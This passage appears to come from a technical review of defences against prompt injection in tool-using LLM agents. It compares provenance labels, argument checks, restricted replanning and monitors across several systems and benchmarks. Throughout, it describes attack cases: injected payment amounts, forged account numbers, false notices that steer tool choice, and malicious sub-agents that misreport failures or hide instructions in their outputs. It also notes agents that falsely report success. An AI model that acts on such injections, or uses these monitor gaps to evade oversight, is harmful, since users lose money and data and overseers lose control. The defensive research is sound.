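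A second reimplementation of CaMeL allowed far more legitimate tasks than Fan and colleagues' version, which allowed 33.3%. The version in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) checks recipients, participants, file paths and endpoints, and requires each value to appear word for word in the user's request. It allowed all 200 legitimate tasks in one set, 15 of 20 in another and 34 of 50 in a third, where it rejected requests that named a person or endpoint by an alias. The tasks differ and neither version is the original, so neither study's results measure how much CaMeL itself would block.

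Checking only some of a tool call's arguments leaves the others open to attack. Alongside the 200 legitimate tasks, Ameur and colleagues ran 200 attacks, and their CaMeL-style check let 74 through, all on arguments it did not inspect, such as attachments, database queries and message text. Xiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to repay Joe for flowers from a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online, and an injected instruction raises it. A rule that checks only the recipient allows the payment because Joe is the right person.

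PACT has an advantage here, because an argument without a specification fails the check at L2 instead of passing unnoticed. But somebody still has to choose the right role for each argument, and an amount of money matches none of the argument names that Fan and colleagues list as typical of the six roles. If the contract's writer assigned the amount the content role, PACT would accept the inflated price.

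### When the user wants the value from untrusted data

Sometimes the user asks the agent to take an authority-bearing value from a source that the monitor does not trust. *Heads of Security* (2026) reproduces such a request from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks for agents. The user asks the agent to pay a bill and names the file, and the account number appears only in the bill.

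PACT's defaults block this payment because the account is a target and needs USER trust, but the file is EXTERNAL. CaMeL's rule for transfers would also block it because the recipient does not come from the user. The rule that Costa and colleagues used in their tests would allow it, and they list the task among those that FIDES can complete. Under that rule, anyone who can edit the file can choose who receives the money.

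An account number can get the same label whether it comes from a genuine bill or a forged one. In both cases, the user names the file, and the same tool reads it and returns the number. A rule based on origins alone must treat the two bills alike, just as the flat monitor treats the two emails alike. To distinguish the bills, a monitor needs evidence from outside them.

Without such evidence, the simplest choice is to block the call, but this can make many legitimate requests fail. Ameur and colleagues measured this effect with their monitor, IntentFlow, which compares each argument with a record of what the user authorised. They gave it 30 legitimate requests and 30 attacks involving network endpoints. When IntentFlow blocked every endpoint it could not match to the request, it stopped all the attacks but completed only 14 of the 30 legitimate requests.

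A version that asked the user about unresolved endpoints completed 28 and still stopped every attack, but Ameur and colleagues assumed that the user always answers correctly. In another set of 50 attacks, this version referred 40 to the user and each counted as blocked, so its security score there depends largely on that assumption.

Real users make mistakes, especially when an agent often asks them for approval. Willison warns that they may start to agree to everything, and mentions an experienced security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. When paying a bill, a user may also have no way to tell whether an unfamiliar account number is right. A confirmation request is more useful if it shows the value's origin, for example that the number comes from a file and that the user has never paid this account before.

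*PerMIT* (2026) describes a defence for agents with persistent memory in which each approval covers one value and one tool, and lasts as long as the system keeps its copy of the value. This reduces repeated questions, but a mistaken approval lasts just as long. *PerMIT* also notes that displayed content can influence what a user types next. If the user copies the account number from the bill into the chat, the monitor will treat it as the user's own words, even though nobody has checked it.

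### Allow-lists and named sources

An allow-list lets someone make the decision earlier and with more care. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, uses the rule that the user must have named the payee or the payee must appear in the account's history. The rule allows a bill from a regular supplier and blocks one from an unknown account. It also allows a transfer to a known payee with private data in the memo field, because it does not check the memo. It cannot help with the first bill from a new supplier.

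Ameur and colleagues tested an allow-list modelled on Progent, another published defence. In one set, the allow-list blocked 19 of 20 attacks and completed all 20 legitimate tasks, while IntentFlow completed 15 of those tasks. They attribute the allow-list's results to the small number of legitimate domains in the set, which made the list easy to write.

The allow-list did much worse on 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted material. In one, the user asks the agent to write to their manager, and the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The allow-list let 39 of the 50 attacks through, and a check on provenance alone let them all through. IntentFlow stopped all 50, but it had been given a correct record of what the user wanted. A trusted origin shows that no stranger supplied the address, but not that the user wanted to write to it.

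Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, deal with part of this problem by setting the accepted sources separately for each task. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model reads the request and decides where each sensitive argument may come from. The accepted sources can include

- the request itself;
- a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as a particular sender's signed email;
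- protected records of the user's own actions, such as completed transactions.

An ordinary program then checks that the whole value appears in text from an accepted source. In the billing example from earlier sections, the user told the agent to take the address from the company inventory. If the platform can authenticate inventory entries, ROPE could accept the address for this task without the company having to let tool output fill the same argument in every task. ROPE could also accept an account number from a bill in a signed email from a supplier the user named. But a number found only in the body of an ordinary file has none of these origins, so ROPE would block it.

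*TraceGrant* (2026) allows an invoice to supply the recipient and the amount once the system has admitted it as evidence for the task. The agent may then make a single payment with those values. In a test, the invoice contained an injected instruction to pay a different account, and the system blocked the transfer because neither the recipient nor the amount followed from the admitted evidence. This check would not stop an attacker who had replaced the account number before the system admitted the invoice.

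### Certificates for single values

PACT's own answer is endorsement at level L3. If a value fails a check, a trusted procedure can examine it and issue a certificate

d = (r, s, ρ, τₘₐₓ),

where r is the failed check or obligation, s is the procedure, ρ is the set of roles in which the value may be used and τₘₐₓ is the most trust that the certificate can give. The monitor then creates a certified copy of the value with the label

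⟨O(v) ∪ {s}, min(τₘₐₓ, τ(s)), B(v) \ {r}⟩,

where τ(s) is the highest trust level that the procedure may certify. The old trust level does not appear in the formula, which is why a certificate can raise it. The original origins all remain, and the procedure joins them.

Suppose a company has a register of supplier bank accounts, and outsiders cannot edit the register. The account number from the bill starts with the label ⟨{`read_file`}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩ and fails the trust check. The `supplier_register` procedure finds the number in the register and certifies it as a target with USER trust. The new label is ⟨{`read_file`, `supplier_register`}, USER, ∅⟩, and the payment can go ahead. The agent cannot use the certified number as a command or a credential.

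Fan and colleagues prove that a certificate cannot remove an origin, exceed its trust limit or work outside its roles. They assume, without proving it, that the procedure is trustworthy. Their experiments do not test this assumption either. L2 already completed every legitimate task without certificates, so L3 could not improve on that result.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives a useful standard for such procedures. An attacker may be able to make the check fail, but must not be able to get a value of their choice accepted. The paper's main method is to compare the value with something the attacker could not have written, such as the user's instruction or a short list of options drawn from trusted context. Asking a second language model whether the value looks right does not meet the standard, because the value can contain text that persuades the model to approve it.

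The register check as described does not fully meet the standard either. It confirms only that the account belongs to some supplier, so an attacker who is also a supplier could put their own account on another company's bill. The procedure should compare the account number on the bill with the register entry for the supplier that the user named.

Costa and colleagues limit the attacker's choice differently, by restricting the type of the answer. If a quarantined model may return only yes or no, untrusted text can influence the agent by at most one bit, and a policy may allow that. This works for a question such as whether an email contains a meeting request, but not for an account number, because the type has to allow the attacker's number as well as the right one.

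Untrusted data can also affect whether the agent asks for an endorsement. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agents, a value stays untrusted if an untrusted decision led the program to endorse it. PACT's label cannot record such a decision. If a web page persuaded the agent to pay a real supplier whom the user did not owe, the supplier's account would still be in the register and could receive a certificate. Comparing the account with the supplier in the user's request would prevent this too.

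A certificate can also be reused within its scope. PACT limits that scope by role, so the agent could pay the same account twice, or use the number in another tool whose contract accepts the same procedure for a target. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a narrower permission for releasing data, valid once for one actor, one sink and one exact payload. The same restriction would suit payments, where a correct account number should not be enough to authorise a second transfer.

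Certificates work best when an independent record already exists. A new supplier is not yet in the register, the account's history or the user's request, so a program has nothing to compare the bill with. The agent can refuse to pay or ask the user to check the number through another channel, such as a call to a phone number not taken from the bill.

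## How can an agent revise its plan without letting untrusted data write it?

Labels and argument rules protect the values in a tool call, but not the plan that led to it. If the planner, the model that chooses the agent's steps, reads untrusted text before choosing the next step, that text can influence which tool it picks, even if every argument comes from the user. An agent that never revises its plan avoids this risk but fails at many ordinary tasks. Several designs therefore let the agent replan but limit what information from untrusted data reaches the planner.

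### Untrusted influence without untrusted arguments

Suppose the vendor's page in the billing example contains a false notice that the vendor has closed the company's account. After reading the notice, the agent calls `disable_service` with the name of the billing service, which the user typed. The argument has the label ⟨{`user`}, USER, ∅⟩ and passes all three of PACT's checks. The call contains no text from the page, but the agent would not have made it without the false notice.

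A monitor can catch this if it also checks the label on the choice of tool, as Costa and colleagues' rules for consequential calls do. That label comes from the context in which the model chose the tool. When the vendor's page is in that context, the label is untrusted, and FIDES blocks `disable_service`.

But untrusted text can also lead an agent to skip a step. If the page includes a false claim that the old address is still valid, the agent may stop without calling `deploy_config`. A check on tool calls can't catch this because the agent never makes the call. To prevent such omissions, a system has to control what the planner reads before deciding.

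### Why a fixed plan is not enough

Xiang and colleagues argue that fixed plans break on harmless errors. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing API and plot the trend. The plan calls an address that the provider has retired, and the server returns the error "410 Gone". A useful agent would consult the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that reads the reply. An agent that cannot change its plan may repeat the failing call until it gives up.

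Debugging is harder still to plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to fix failing tests, the first error log might point to an off-by-one error in a boundary check or to a race condition between two processes. These need very different fixes, and each fix can change what fails next.

A plan could include branches for errors that its writer expects, such as looking up the documentation if an API call fails. Xiang and colleagues accept that this helps with a few errors, but nobody can list every error that debugging might produce. Also, if a plan branches on a signal from outside, an attacker who controls the signal can choose the branch.

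Permissions may have to change when the plan does. When a developer asks why a service keeps crashing, the agent may find the evidence in a production log, and only that log shows which files it should read or edit next. A policy written at the start would have to either block the log or allow access to far more than the task needs.

These examples show that some tasks need replanning, but not how common such tasks are. Xiang and colleagues wrote a position paper without experiments, and AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind.

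Replanning also requires telling harmless revisions from malicious ones. Changing the API's path from `/v1/invoices` to `/v2/invoices/search` may be right, but comparing the two strings doesn't show whether the new path is relevant to the task or introduces a risky data source. Xiang and colleagues suggest two safeguards but test neither. The first is to give this decision to a language model that receives only a structured record of the proposed change, never the raw web page or error message. The second is to have a model write a small program to check each tool result, such as one that accepts a revenue figure only from the right cell of a table.

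### CaMeL's program

CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the planner by having it write a complete program first. Willison describes the steps:

1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it asks a quarantined model, which returns a value of a specified type.
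3. The interpreter records which variables derive from which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks that record against a policy.

If a user asks the agent to send Bob a reminder and Bob's address is in the last email, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and calls `send_email`. Because the plan is fixed, the email cannot add a step, but it can supply a false address. The policy check can catch this because the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the email.

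This record corrects a flaw in Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern. That design also separated a planner from a quarantined model, but it did not track where the extracted address came from. An attacker could therefore redirect a message without changing the plan.

Xiang and colleagues describe CaMeL's plan as fixed throughout execution. If so, it can complete the sales task only if the original program includes a way to find the new API address. Branches can also hide the influence of untrusted data. If a program sends a message only when an email contains a certain word, a record of which variables derive from which others would not show the email's influence unless the interpreter also labelled everything inside the branch, as Fenton's machine did.

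### FIDES: hidden variables and small answers

FIDES lets the planner choose each step after seeing the trusted parts of earlier results. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. If adding a field would make the context less trusted, the software stores that field in a hidden variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner may see an email's date but not its subject or body.

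The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool by name, and the software inserts the contents just before the call. The contents keep their own label, separate from the label on the choice of tool. The planner can also read the variable, but the software then joins the variable's label with the context's label, so the policy may block later calls.

Whether the planner needs to open anything depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Sending someone a summary of three emails is data-independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary and the planner can forward it unread. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent. FIDES can do this as follows:

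1. It reads the emails into hidden variables.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker can make the answer wrong or invent the meeting's details, but cannot name a different tool. FIDES adds a value's type to its label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a list to free text. This lets a policy make an exception for yes-or-no answers.

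A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a list of 16 possible next steps gives an attacker at most 4 bits per answer. Even one bit could do serious harm, though, if a false yes leads to a payment. The planner must also write the list before it reads the untrusted text. It can do this when it knows the options in advance, such as replying to an email or forwarding it, but not when it needs an unknown value, such as the path of a log file it hasn't found yet.

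Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them, so their results do not show how well the method above works in practice. In those tests, FIDES failed many banking tasks, as intended. These tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context too untrusted for the agent to make a payment.

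Hiding text can also lead a planner to act on partial information. In another banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner received the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, flagged a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the change broke no rule, but the planner did not have the field most likely to explain the transaction.

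FIDES does not fully control implicit influence when the aim is to protect secrets. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if two states of the agent's data look the same to an outsider, they still look the same after the calls the agent actually made are applied to both. It does not consider whether the agent would have made different calls in the other state. If an agent posts a public message only when a private email contains certain news, anyone who sees the message can infer something about the email. Preventing this would largely mean forbidding calls with publicly visible effects after any private read, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

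### A planner that knows the rules

The planner in FIDES does not know which calls the policy will block, so it can make its context less trusted for no benefit. In one test, it did this by requesting an untrusted list of Slack channels even though the user had named the channel. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, address this with Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES.

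Prudentia's planner sees its context's label and a description of each tool's policy. Before it opens a hidden variable, it is supposed to call a planning tool that makes it justify the decision and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents, and if the user does, the context stays trusted. If an email contains ten tasks that each need a consequential call, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. When the agent only needs to read something and report back, it can open the variable without asking.

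None of this changes the policy checks. If the planner makes a poor choice, the monitor still blocks the resulting call or asks the user to approve it.

Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without any approval or endorsement. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1%, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for an agent with one label for its whole context. With o4-mini, when approvals were available, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%) but needed about half as many interventions (19.2 compared with 36.8 on average across the whole benchmark). The intervention totals count only successful runs and assume that the user agreed each time.

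Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. Attackers diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. However, the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. The agent could do this without reading anything a stranger had written, so the test did not involve replanning from untrusted data.

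Endorsing text is riskier than approving a call such as a payment, where the user can check the recipient and the amount. Before endorsing a long email, the user has to notice any sentence that might mislead the agent. Once they endorse it, the system treats every later call as the product of a trusted context. The AgentDojo experiments rest on the assumption that people stop harmful actions, so they do not measure how often a user would endorse a malicious email.

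### Progent, PFI and DRIFT

Other defences let an agent adapt by having language models update its rules, hide tool results or filter them. Xiang and colleagues criticise three:

- Progent uses explicit rules for tools, such as one that forbids listing private repositories. As the agent works, another model reads the unrestricted tool results and updates the plan or the rules. An attacker who can mislead that model can loosen the rules.
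- PFI (Prompt Flow Integrity) replaces untrusted tool results with placeholders before the acting model sees them. Xiang and colleagues object that some tasks need the hidden information and that models may struggle to work with placeholders.
- DRIFT writes a plan from the user's request. One model then decides whether to change the plan as the agent works, while another removes suspicious text from tool results. This reduces what the first model sees, but an attacker who adapts to the filter may still be able to mislead it.

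The objection to PFI is about utility, while the other two are about security. According to Xiang and colleagues, the paper that introduced PFI notes the difficulty with placeholders. Kolluri and colleagues add that PFI can ask the user to authorise the use of untrusted data in tool calls and planning decisions. Tasks that need hidden information may therefore still be possible, though the user has to make the security decision.

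Xiang and colleagues identify places in Progent and DRIFT where an attacker's text can reach a model that makes security decisions. They did not attack either system themselves, so they do not establish how often an attack would succeed.

### Kaer's failure reports

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of small answers to replanning. In the Kaer system, an orchestrator divides a task among several agents, such as one that browses the web and one that writes code. The paper assumes that one of these agents may be malicious. This attacker is stronger than a stranger who edits a web page, because the attacker controls everything the agent reports. The paper also assumes that the orchestrator, planner, tools and policies are trustworthy.

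A plan in Kaer is a sequence of subtasks S₁, …, S_N. Each subtask S_j specifies an agent A_j, the capabilities C_j that the agent may use, an instruction P_j and the outputs of any earlier subtasks it needs. The orchestrator accepts a plan only if it meets four conditions:

- A_j offers every capability in C_j.
- The policy for the task permits every capability in C_j.
- If S_j uses the output of S_i, the policy for agent A_i allows its output to reach A_j.
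- Some later subtask uses the output of every subtask except the last.

A gateway between the agents and their tools blocks calls outside C_j. It does not inspect the arguments of permitted calls.

Kaer replans only when a subtask fails. The failing agent chooses one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "information not found", "capability not granted" or "directive incorrect". The planner receives those reasons with suggested repairs for each. It also receives the user's request, the current plan and its own earlier repairs, but no text that an agent has written. An agent can write a progress report, but the orchestrator returns it only to that same agent, if the agent retries the subtask.

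The planner can change the plan only with seven operators:

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| RE-EXECUTE | Runs a subtask again without changes |
| REVISE-DIRECTIVE | Gives a subtask a new instruction |
| RESCOPE | Changes the capabilities a subtask may use |
| REASSIGN | Gives a subtask to another agent |
| INSERT | Adds a subtask |
| PRUNE | Removes a subtask |
| REWIRE | Connects a subtask to an earlier output, or disconnects it |

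The orchestrator applies the proposed changes to a copy of the plan and checks the result against the four conditions. Together, the operators could build almost any plan, so this check matters as much as the restricted reports. If a repair needs a capability that the task policy does not permit, the user has to authorise it. Completed subtasks never change, and a fixed budget limits how many failures the planner may try to repair.

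In the sales example, the agent could report "directive incorrect" when it finds that the API address no longer works. The planner could then add a subtask to find the new address in the documentation and connect its output to the failed subtask, so the address would pass between agents without the planner reading it. But Kaer would not check whether the address was genuine, so value labels would still be useful at the final call.

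An agent can report 12 of the 13 conditions, alone or in combination. The gateway records the 13th when an agent does not reply in time. An agent can therefore send at most 4,095 different reports, or just under 12 bits per failure. The planner interprets these bits only as reasons for failure, so the agent cannot use them to spell out an instruction.

A malicious agent can still influence repairs with false reports. Mallick and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly claims to be missing an input, so that the planner connects the agent to the outputs of more and more earlier subtasks. The agent can obtain only outputs that the policies allow it to receive, and each claim uses up part of the repair budget. They conclude that Kaer limits this attack but does not prevent it.

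### The Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues built Cintra, a benchmark with 14 tasks that each have an obstacle the user's request does not mention. In five tasks, an agent or tool fails, for instance because a website limits the number of requests. In another five, the necessary steps become clear only during the work, as when each repair to a broken program reveals another error. In the remaining four, the location or format of the data is unknown at the start.

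Cintra also has 14 attack objectives, such as changing the user's task, running a planted script, locking a database or making the system stop early. The malicious agent is always the one that reads files, because every task uses that agent. Pairing the objectives with suitable tasks gave 164 combinations. Running each task and each combination five times produced 70 legitimate runs and 820 attacks per system for each model.

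Kaer was compared with two other systems. Magentic-One, which has no defence, reads each agent's reply before choosing the next step. ControlValve adds two checks that it derives from the user's task before any agent runs: a grammar of permitted sequences of agents, and rules for the instructions that each agent may receive. When a check fails, ControlValve can choose another agent, but only within the original grammar.

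Mallick and colleagues argue that more flexibility would weaken ControlValve. A grammar that allowed for every possible failure would permit almost anything. If ControlValve instead wrote a new grammar from the agents' reports, a malicious agent could influence the rules.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is utility and the second is security, both as percentages.

| System | gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.6-terra | deepseek-v4-pro |
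|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3 / 92.3 | 65.7 / 88.0 | 41.4 / 79.9 |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3 / 75.7 | 60.0 / 76.3 | 51.4 / 72.3 |
| ControlValve | 54.3 / 69.8 | 34.3 / 80.4 | 54.3 / 78.7 |
| ControlValve without rules for instructions | 75.7 / 42.2 | 68.6 / 59.1 | 55.7 / 60.2 |
| Magentic-One | 91.4 / 35.0 | 78.6 / 47.8 | 84.3 / 50.1 |

Kaer was the most secure system with all three models, but with deepseek-v4-pro its advantage over ControlValve almost disappeared and its utility was also lower. Magentic-One always completed the most tasks. These results call for some caution because Mallick and colleagues designed both Kaer and the benchmark, and the 70 legitimate runs repeat only 14 tasks. Kaer's ten-point lead in utility over ControlValve with gpt-5.6-sol amounts to seven runs.

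Checking each instruction is not enough, because an attack can succeed by stopping the orchestrator from sending one. With gpt-5.6-sol, attempts to make the system drop an agent that the task needed succeeded 80% of the time against ControlValve and 54% against Magentic-One, but never against Kaer. ControlValve applies its rules to the instructions that the orchestrator sends, so it could not detect a missing one. It did better when the attack required a conspicuous instruction. Attempts to lock a database succeeded 5% of the time against ControlValve and 20% against Kaer.

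### The cost of leaving out free text

The free-text version of Kaer differs from the standard one only in that its planner receives failure reports in free text instead of a fixed vocabulary, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the vocabulary. With gpt-5.6-sol, 199 of the 820 attacks succeeded against the free-text version, compared with 63 against the standard one. The figures were 194 and 98 with gpt-5.6-terra, and 227 and 165 with deepseek-v4-pro.

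The restriction had a less consistent effect on utility. With free-text reports, Kaer completed seven more legitimate runs each on gpt-5.6-sol and deepseek-v4-pro, but four fewer on gpt-5.6-terra.

With both gpt-5.6 models, Kaer solved the same eight of the 14 tasks. Most of the other six required the planner to learn something specific during the run, such as where to find some data. An agent could report "information not found" but could not tell the planner that the data was on a particular website. The system could complete such tasks with free-text reports, but these would also let a malicious agent name a harmful source.

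Kaer failed another task, summarizing complaints from a mailbox and a document store, because the initial plan did not include reading every source. Each agent completed its part and reported success, so Kaer never replanned. This problem was more common with deepseek-v4-pro, whose agents often reported success after producing wrong results.

### Attacks in successful outputs

Kaer's threat model excludes attacks carried in subtask outputs. If a malicious agent reports success and hides an instruction in its output, the orchestrator passes that output to the next agent that needs it. That agent may then follow the instruction with its own permissions, without any change to the plan. Cintra counts this as a successful attack, so Kaer's scores include attacks that Kaer does not claim to stop.

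This explains why Mallick and colleagues give two sets of security figures for the same system. The higher figures, 92.3% with gpt-5.6-sol and 88.0% with gpt-5.6-terra, come from attacks in which the malicious agent could choose whether to report success or failure. The lower figures, 86.6% and 87.0%, are the baseline for a test of an extra check on outputs. The malicious agent always reported success in that test, so it almost certainly did so in the baseline too.

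The malicious agent that could choose its strategy did worse because it sometimes reported failure, and Kaer's defence is strongest against that strategy. A better attacker would have learned to report success, so for the two gpt-5.6 models, the lower figures are a better measure of Kaer's security without the extra check. With deepseek-v4-pro, the agent that could choose did better than one with a fixed strategy, mainly because the planner left the malicious agent out of the plan more often when its strategy was fixed.

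In the extra check, a language model compares each successful output with the instruction for that subtask. If the model rejects the output, it can send the planner only conditions from the existing list. The check raised security to 96.8% with both gpt-5.6 models. With deepseek-v4-pro, it also raised the number of legitimate runs completed from 29 to 38 out of 70, because it caught some wrong results that agents had reported as successes.

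The checking model has to read the malicious agent's text and could be misled by it. If it accepts a bad output, the result is no worse than if Kaer had no check. If it rejects one, the planner receives only conditions that the agent could have reported directly. But the attack instructions in Cintra target the plan and the other agents, so the 96.8% does not show how well the check would withstand a direct attack.

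Most of the remaining successful attacks involved giving a subtask to another agent. After the check rejected the malicious agent's output, the planner looked for a replacement, as it would in a normal repair, and chose the agent that the attacker wanted.

### What each design leaves open

The designs differ in how much untrusted data can influence the plan and in which tasks they give up as a result.

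| Design | What an attacker can still influence | Tasks it cannot complete |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Values taken from untrusted data, and the choice of branch if the program depends on those data | Tasks that need a step missing from the original program |
| FIDES | Hidden values and small typed answers; later planning if the planner opens untrusted text, although policy limits the calls that follow | Tasks in which open-ended untrusted text must decide on a consequential action |
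| Prudentia | The same as FIDES, plus any planning based on text that the user wrongly endorses | The same as FIDES, unless the user helps |
| PFI | Values behind placeholders, plus any use that the user wrongly authorises | Tasks that need the hidden text, unless the user authorises its use |
| Progent and DRIFT | Rules or plans, if untrusted text misleads the model that updates them | No type of task excluded by design |
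| ControlValve | Which permitted agents run, and whether the orchestrator omits a step | Tasks that need an agent or instruction its original rules forbid |
| Kaer | Which failures an agent reports, and what it passes to other agents as output | Tasks in which the planner must learn a specific fact during the run |

The debugging example is difficult for every design that keeps free text from the planner. If an untrusted error message contains the path of a log file, FIDES can pass the path to a file-reading tool without showing it to the planner, provided the policy allows this. Kaer can also pass it from one agent to another. Both work because reading a file is already the next step in the plan.

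If the log describes an unfamiliar repair, the planner needs that description to choose a tool. A short list of predefined options helps only if someone anticipated the repair. Otherwise, either the planner must read the log and lose access to some tools, or the user must decide whether to trust the log.

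## Can a value's origin be recovered after a model has rewritten it?

A language model reads its whole context and returns new text, so an address it writes contains no record of which message supplied it. Giving the output the labels of everything the model read is safe, but it blocks many legitimate tool calls.

A more precise rule keeps only the labels of messages that affected the model's output, which requires identifying those messages. Keeping too many labels makes the monitor block legitimate calls, and dropping one that mattered lets untrusted data pass as trusted.

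Three variants of the billing example show what such a rule has to detect. In each, the agent reads a vendor's web page and then calls `deploy_config` with an address.

- The page lists an address, and the agent copies it exactly.
- The page gives a host name and a port number in separate columns of a table. The agent joins them and adds `https://`.
- The company inventory lists a main address and a backup. A sentence on the page falsely claims that the main address is about to close, so the agent picks the backup. No text from the page appears in the call.

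### Matching arguments to earlier text

In the controlled tests described so far, Fan and colleagues gave PACT the correct label for every value. For use with real agents they added a resolver, a program that infers the label of each argument. It tries these rules in order:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed, or a constant from the agent framework, it takes that label.
2. If the value exactly matches a field or an identifier in an earlier tool result, it takes the label of that field.
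3. If the value is a recognised transformation of known values, the resolver merges their labels.
4. If the origin is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, the resolver assigns low trust.
5. For any other argument, it asks a language model to classify the origin, and assigns a conservative label if the model's confidence is low.

Because the fourth rule comes before the fifth, the language model never determines the origin of a recipient, path or command. An attacker who manipulates the model can affect only arguments such as message bodies, which usually accept external data. However, legitimate values can also fail. If a user asks for "the backup server in Frankfurt" and the agent correctly turns this into a host name, the resolver may find neither a match nor a known transformation, in which case the call fails.

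Exact matching can also assign a value too much trust, because it shows that a source contained the value but not why the agent used it. Suppose the user's message mentions both the old and new addresses of a service, and a web page persuades the agent to keep the old one. The resolver finds the old address in the user's message and gives it USER trust.

### Limiting what the model reads

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, restrict the model's input before it writes anything, so that they know which messages could have influenced the output. Their system works as follows:

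1. It divides the conversation into regions, each with a label for trust and secrecy.
2. A screener selects the regions that the next step needs.
3. The system combines the labels of the selected regions.
4. It hides every region whose label is more restrictive than the combined label.
5. The model chooses the next tool call from what remains.
6. If the tool's policy does not accept the combined label, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

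The fourth step depends on labels and only indirectly on the screener's selection. If the screener selects only the user's message, the combined label is trusted and the system hides every web page. If it selects one web page, the combined label becomes untrusted, so other pages with the same label stay visible, but the policy can stop a sensitive call. Tool results inherit the combined label of the step that requested them, so hiding a page later also hides the results of calls made while it was visible.

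This is why Zhong and colleagues argue that a mistake by the screener cannot compromise security. If the screener overlooks the vendor's page, the system hides that page from the model. The model may then lack information it needs, which reduces utility. But the argument relies on the initial labels being correct. In one of their tests, an injected instruction was in text labelled as the user's own, and the system did not track the instruction.

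With two trust levels, an attacker who misleads the screener can still influence whether the model works with or without untrusted text. If an injected sentence made the screener treat all untrusted messages as irrelevant, the system would hide both the attacker's page and an email containing a genuine warning. The agent would then act on trusted but incomplete information.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first is a language model that receives the conversation with each region marked and identifies the regions that matter. The second uses attention, the weight a language model gives each part of its input when it produces a word. A small open model processes the agent's input and a preliminary output, and a trained classifier uses the attention scores to predict which regions mattered.

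The attention scores come from a different model, because users cannot access those of commercial models such as GPT-4o. In an early check on 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls, Zhong and colleagues found that 74% to 86% of the scores for unrelated pairs were below 0.2. For related pairs, the share was 14% when GPT-4o ran the agent but 44% when Claude did. A low score was therefore weak evidence that Claude had not used an input. The final classifier, trained on 40 cases from AgentDojo, reached 81% accuracy on test data.

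A test of the whole system used 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. When the policy did not allow a call, the system skipped it instead of asking a user. It stopped all attacks that violated the policy. Without attacks, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The loss was much larger on the Slack tasks, where the agents completed only 22% and 33%, respectively. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a website and act on what it finds, so even a perfect screener would have to mark the resulting call as untrusted.

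A second test measured the accuracy of the labels. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving private data and recorded which kinds of data each tool call used. The language-model screener produced exactly the right label 70.0% of the time and the attention screener 57.3%. By this measure, the attention screener was barely better than doing no inference and assuming that every call used all the private data in the conversation, which gave the right label 56.7% of the time.

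The attention screener asked for unnecessary confirmation in 6 of the 37 tasks and the language-model screener in 3, compared with 11 for a system that always asked. But each screener also failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have, and both roughly doubled the time and cost of AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Generating the answer again

Zhong and colleagues describe a more direct approach by Siddiqui and colleagues, which removes documents from the model's input, regenerates the answer and looks for the smallest set of documents that still gives a similar answer. The output then needs only the labels of that set. If the system also replaces the original answer with the regenerated one, the text of the removed documents cannot have reached the output.

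This method relies on the model's observed behaviour rather than another model's guess, but it can take many model calls because ten documents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets. According to Zhong and colleagues, a faster version uses levels of trust instead of single documents, but still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels. They add that the method labels only the model's response and does not specify how labels should pass through later tool calls.

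The definition of "similar" also matters, because two drafts of a payment request may have almost identical text but different account numbers. For authority-bearing arguments, a system would have to compare the exact values as well as the overall wording.

### Asking the agent for its sources

The agent can also report where it got each value. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds fields to each tool's description that require the agent to name the sources of every argument and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. It removes these fields before the tool runs and uses the reports to build a graph with edges from the user's message and earlier tool calls to the arguments that used them.

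From this graph, Agent-Sentry counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. Let S be the set of sources reported for an argument. The depth of S is the largest value that any source c in S contributes:

- 0, if c is not an untrusted retrieval;
- 1 plus the greatest depth among the arguments of c, if it is.

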